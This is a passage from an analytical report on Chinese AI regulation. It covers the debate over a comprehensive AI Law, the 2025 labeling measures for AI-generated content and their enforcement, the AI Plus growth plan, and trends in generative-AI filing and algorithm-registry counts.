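This is probably the best argument for a law, but it holds only if the law is specific. Cheng and Zheng Zhifeng, another contributor to the roundtable, expected a fairly general text that left the details for later. The scholars' draft does not define the "certain level" at which a foundation model becomes critical. If regulators filled in such gaps, a law might well strengthen filing without giving companies much more protection.

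Wang and Wang's opponents both wanted faster development, and disagreed mainly about whether a comprehensive law would help yet. Zhang Linghan, who had used much the same slogan as Wang in the 2023 debate over the generative AI rules, used it again to argue for a law. She traced the slogan to Premier Li Qiang's meeting with German business leaders in June 2023. In her view, a law would help the industry by improving access to computing power and data, exempting research and open-source AI, and protecting companies that comply from some penalties.

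### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

Wang's approach prevailed in 2025. On October 28 the Standing Committee amended the 2017 Cybersecurity Law to add its first article on AI, effective January 1, 2026. The draft that lawmakers read in September had nothing on AI, according to Caixin Global, and the article went into the second draft after suggestions from lawmakers and the public.

The article supports AI development and the use of AI in cybersecurity, and covers ethics and risk monitoring. It creates no detailed duties for companies, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* points out, so it didn't change who files or how. It does give regulators a basis in national law for later AI rules, which they lacked before. Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer cited by Caixin Global, considered this approach more practical than waiting for a comprehensive law that wasn't ready.

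### The comprehensive law returns in 2026

The State Council changed its wording again in May 2026. Its new plan, quoted in *Legal Daily*, calls for work to "accelerate" on "comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) for the healthy development of AI. The 2025 plan had neither phrase. The government also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, so it is still pursuing narrower laws.

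The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, has since gone further. *Securities Times*'s *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reports that the commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, said on July 31 that it would speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law", the name that disappeared from the State Council's plan in 2025. On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of one of the commission's departments, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation as the framework for China's other AI rules, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

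Despite these promises, the NPC Standing Committee's 2026 plan repeats the 2025 wording on AI, and none of the 34 bills it lists for review is an AI law. The committee can still take up an unlisted bill to carry out a decision of the party leadership, but the government would first need a text it was ready to submit. Legal 500 reports that the government has published no official draft, and Caixin confirmed that China still had no unified national AI law as of early November. Scholars have kept writing their own proposals, and a group at Zhejiang University released the latest in October 2026.

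## Content labeling and the emphasis on growth in 2025

The CAC kept making its own rules while the AI Law was losing its place in the government's plans. In September 2024, it released a first draft of measures on labeling AI-generated content and took comments until October 14, as Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024) reported. It issued the measures on March 14, 2025, together with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025).

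The measures took effect on September 1, 2025. A mandatory national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), took effect the same day and provides detailed labeling methods and examples.

### Explicit and implicit labels

Providers had been required to label content since the deep synthesis rules of January 2023. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) distinguish two kinds of label. In a statement reposted on zgm.cn, the CAC said that the measures fill in the details of the existing requirement and respond to public concern about false information.

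An explicit label is one that people can see or hear. For text, it can be a notice at the beginning, middle or end, and for audio, it can be a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm. Videos need a notice on the opening screen and around the player.

An implicit label is a record in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored in the file's header. The label includes the provider's name or code, a reference number, and information on the nature of the content. The measures also encourage digital watermarks but don't require them.

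Services must add an implicit label to everything they generate. They must add an explicit label only to content on the 2023 list of material that might mislead people, such as synthetic voices and face swaps. Neither duty depends on the public-opinion test, so even a small service that doesn't have to file must label its content.

### How a platform handles an unlabeled file

Suppose Heron, the invented chatbot company, adds an image generator, and an advertising designer uses it to make a realistic picture of a politician. Heron must put a visible notice on the picture and a record in the metadata, and the notice must stay on the downloaded file. Heron may supply a copy without the notice if the designer asks for one and the service agreement makes the designer's labeling duties clear, but it must then keep the logs for at least six months. The metadata record stays in the file because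 this exception covers only explicit labels, such as the notice.

If the designer posts the picture on a social media platform, the designer has to declare that it is AI-generated. The platform must provide a way to do this, and must also check the file itself:

| What the platform finds | Notice it adds beside the picture |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the picture as AI-generated | It is AI-generated |
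| No such metadata, but the user declares it | It may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated |
| None of these | None required |

When the platform adds a notice, it also writes its name or code and a reference number into the metadata, which should help the next platform that receives the file.

Metadata is easy to lose, however. A screenshot of the picture is a new file without Heron's record, and if the person who posts it doesn't disclose that it is AI-generated, the platform has to detect that from the picture alone. The measures forbid people to remove labels maliciously or to offer tools for doing so, but someone who takes a screenshot may have no malicious intent. Much therefore depends on the platform's detection software, and the measures don't specify how accurate it has to be. Software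 that is too sensitive will put "suspected" notices on real photographs.

Zhang Linghan, who helped write the tests for large-model filing, described the aim as limiting false and harmful information as far as possible without affecting the user experience, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. The option of a copy without a visible label fits that aim. It makes AI images usable in advertising or film, but it also puts more images without visible labels into circulation.

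### Labels in filing, app stores and enforcement

A company has to submit materials on its labels when it files an algorithm or goes through a security assessment, so labeling did not become a third filing track. Heron would have to add these materials to the papers it already submits. App stores have to ask whether each new app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labeling materials. The labeling measures leave penalties to existing laws and rules.

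The CAC announced its first large action against apps on November 25, 2025, less than three months after the measures took effect. Some services had added no visible labels, or had left the required information out of the metadata, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. Some platforms had not checked metadata or had given users no way to declare AI content. The CAC summoned the operators and gave them deadlines to fix the problems. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) adds that officials had apps removed from app stores or shut down.

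The CAC has enforced the labeling rules against large companies too. On April 28, 2026, it announced action over labeling failures at three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying (known abroad as CapCut), the virtual-character app Catbox and the image and video generator Jimeng. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that local officials issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible. The CAC gave no details of the penalties, as Reuters noted, so it is hard to tell whether they would worry a company of ByteDance's size.

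The CAC has also punished people who post AI content. In February 2026 it reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). By September a wider campaign against the misuse of AI had removed 5.61 million items and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse, removes 5.6 million pieces* (2026). These totals are a poor measure of compliance with the labeling rules because they also include fabricated news, impersonation and, in the later campaign, violent content and material harmful to children. They also do not show how much unlabeled AI content still circulates.

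The September campaign extended the role of app stores. The stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo tightened their vetting and began rechecking apps they already listed, so an app accepted before the labeling rules could now be removed.

### The push for growth after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the most advanced American ones. The Carnegie Endowment says China's leaders reacted with "newly found confidence". In February Xi Jinping met technology founders and other business leaders, including Jack Ma of Alibaba. Officials had halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Ma's financial technology company, in 2020 and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021, so Ma's presence strongly suggested that the government wanted private technology companies on its side again.

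The message was more mixed in April, when the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI. The leadership promised to develop and improve AI laws and policies, and Xi warned that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges.

The main growth policy was the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), issued in August and usually called the AI Plus plan. It promotes AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. Before then, AI Plus was more of a slogan, and the Carnegie Endowment called it "a policy meme", but local governments were already acting on it. Liaoning province, for instance, wanted an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. The August plan set national targets and put the National Development and Reform Commission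 in charge of coordination.

The plan aims for "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. It doesn't define the rate or say what it is a percentage of, so the targets may be less ambitious than they sound. Elsewhere the plan counts AI phones, connected cars, smart home devices and wearables among smart terminals. If owning one new phone is enough to count, China could reach the targets without much change in how factories or hospitals work.

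The plan keeps filing and, in a single sentence, calls on officials to "optimize" the systems for security assessment and filing, which could mean fewer forms, better tests or both. The next item calls for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. It also calls for an "inclusive and prudent" approach that sorts AI into categories and grades, but neither provision exempts anyone from filing.

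### Did policy turn toward growth in 2025?

Anyone who wants to argue that it did can point to the founders' meeting, the AI Plus plan and the State Council's decision in May to stop naming the AI Law. The Carnegie Endowment dates the turn much earlier. In its account, Chinese leaders loosen control over technology when they feel behind and the economy is weak, and tighten it when they feel strong. It divides the period since 2017 into four parts:

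| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident | Crackdown on technology companies, first algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT | Looser rules to help companies catch up |
| Since early 2025 | Confident again after DeepSeek | Unsettled, with early signs of tighter control |

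Policy had turned toward growth more than two years before DeepSeek released R1, and the company's success should, if anything, have pushed policy back toward control. The Carnegie Endowment cites signs of such a move, including the labeling measures and a plan for national digital IDs, which would reduce the information companies have about their users and increase what the government has. It also cites reports that officials in Zhejiang screened DeepSeek's potential investors and that some of the company's staff had handed over their passports.

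It doesn't predict a full crackdown, because the economy was still weak. Venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. For the first time since 2017, weak economic growth and confidence in technology were pushing policy in opposite directions.

The early date for the loosening is well supported, since the softer generative AI rules of July 2023 and Wang Hongyu's speech of July 2024 both came before R1.

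The evidence that DeepSeek led to renewed control in 2025 is weaker. The CAC published its draft labeling rules four months before R1, and they built on a duty that dated from 2023. The reported restrictions on DeepSeek's investors and staff seem aimed at protecting secrets and keeping talent in China, which a government focused on growth might want just as much. Timing also weakens the other side's best evidence, the AI Plus plan. The Carnegie Endowment traces the plan to the Central Economic Work Conference of 2024, so DeepSeek can't have inspired it, though DeepSeek's success may have made the final version more ambitious.

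Later rules are better evidence, and they mostly support the view that control continued. IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law* describes ethics rules under which high-risk projects, including algorithms that can mobilize public opinion, would need a second review by experts. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and offer emotional interaction. Bird & Bird reports that providers would have to remind users about every two hours that they were talking to an AI, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor.

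The government could push hard for AI adoption in 2025 without relaxing its checks on public chatbots, and nothing in that year's rules suggests that it relaxed them much. AI Plus is largely about factories, farms, hospitals and government offices, and a company that uses a model only in-house doesn't have to file it. Filing and labeling apply to services for the public. Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that more emphasis on growth means less control.

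### What the filing counts show

Officials could still have become more lenient in practice, and the most obvious figure to check is the number of services that complete large-model filing. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) totals for 2023 and 2024. The later figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Apps that only had to register are in a separate column.

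| Period | Services newly filed | Average per month | Total filed at end | Total apps registered at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August to December 2023 | 64 | 14 | 64 | No figure |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 748 | 435 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 50 | 1,245 | 955 |

The Carnegie Endowment cites the rise from 64 filings in 2023 to 238 in 2024 as a sign that the CAC was more confident that it could control models' output. But the Interim Measures were in force for only four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly pace rose by only about 40 percent. The pace nearly doubled in 2025, which seems to better support the idea of a turn toward growth that year.

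Demand could explain most of it, though. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up 141.7 percent in a year, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). The total number of filed services grew 148 percent over the same year. Officials may also have become faster with practice, and companies may have become better at preparing their paperwork once the pass marks were public.

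All of this could have happened without the tests getting easier. The CAC's announcements count only the services that passed, and leave out refusals, withdrawn applications and waiting times. The 446 filings in 2025 could have come from 500 applications or from 2,000, which would suggest very different levels of strictness.

The new safety standard for generative AI took effect on November 1, 2025, when 611 services had completed filing, by Bird & Bird's count. Another 137 completed it in the next two months, compared with 73 in the two months before. The totals don't show why the number rose. The new standard may not have been an obstacle, or officials may have been finishing applications that companies had prepared under the old criteria.

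Registrations made up about a quarter of all filed and registered services at the end of 2024 and 43 percent by October 2026. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 apps, while the CAC completed 133 filings. A growing share of public AI services therefore reaches users without a separate national review, even if the review of the underlying models is as strict as ever.

### The algorithm registry and local subsidies

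The algorithm registry is much larger, and its totals are easy to confuse with those for large-model filing. The Carnegie Endowment uses the name "algorithm registry" for the generative AI filings. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organizations by November 2025. Generative AI services accounted for 67.3 percent of the entries, and companies that supply the technology to others for another 20 percent. The registry originally covered recommendation, search, ranking, filtering and scheduling algorithms, but their share had shrunk to about an eighth of the total.

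That works out at around 3,900 entries for generative AI services, when only 611 services had completed large-model filing and 306 apps had registered. The gap is probably so wide because each algorithm needs its own entry and the registry also covers deep synthesis tools such as voice and face generators. The 5,822 entries are not a count of approved AI models.

Tencent had the most entries, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23, Baidu with 19, SenseTime with 16 and the chatbot company Xiaobing with 14. But 76 percent of the organizations had filed just one algorithm. DeepSeek had two, the first of which appeared in the June 2024 list, seven months before R1 made the company famous. The registry was useful to officials here because it gave them a record of DeepSeek well before most people had heard of it, although they could hardly have known from a list of thousands which start-up to watch.

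Local governments have their own reasons to want more filings. Shenzhen's subsidy for filed algorithms is one of several local schemes that Pi and colleagues describe as ways to encourage compliance and attract AI companies. Beijing advertises its share of the national total, which the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) puts at more than 200 large models, or 30 percent.

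Shenzhen's maximum of 1 million yuan is small next to what a large developer spends on training a model. But it may be more than a start-up with a single simple algorithm would spend on the paperwork, which could make filing worthwhile even if the company isn't sure that the public-opinion test applies to it. Some of the growth in filings may therefore come from companies that filed only to get the money or the official number.
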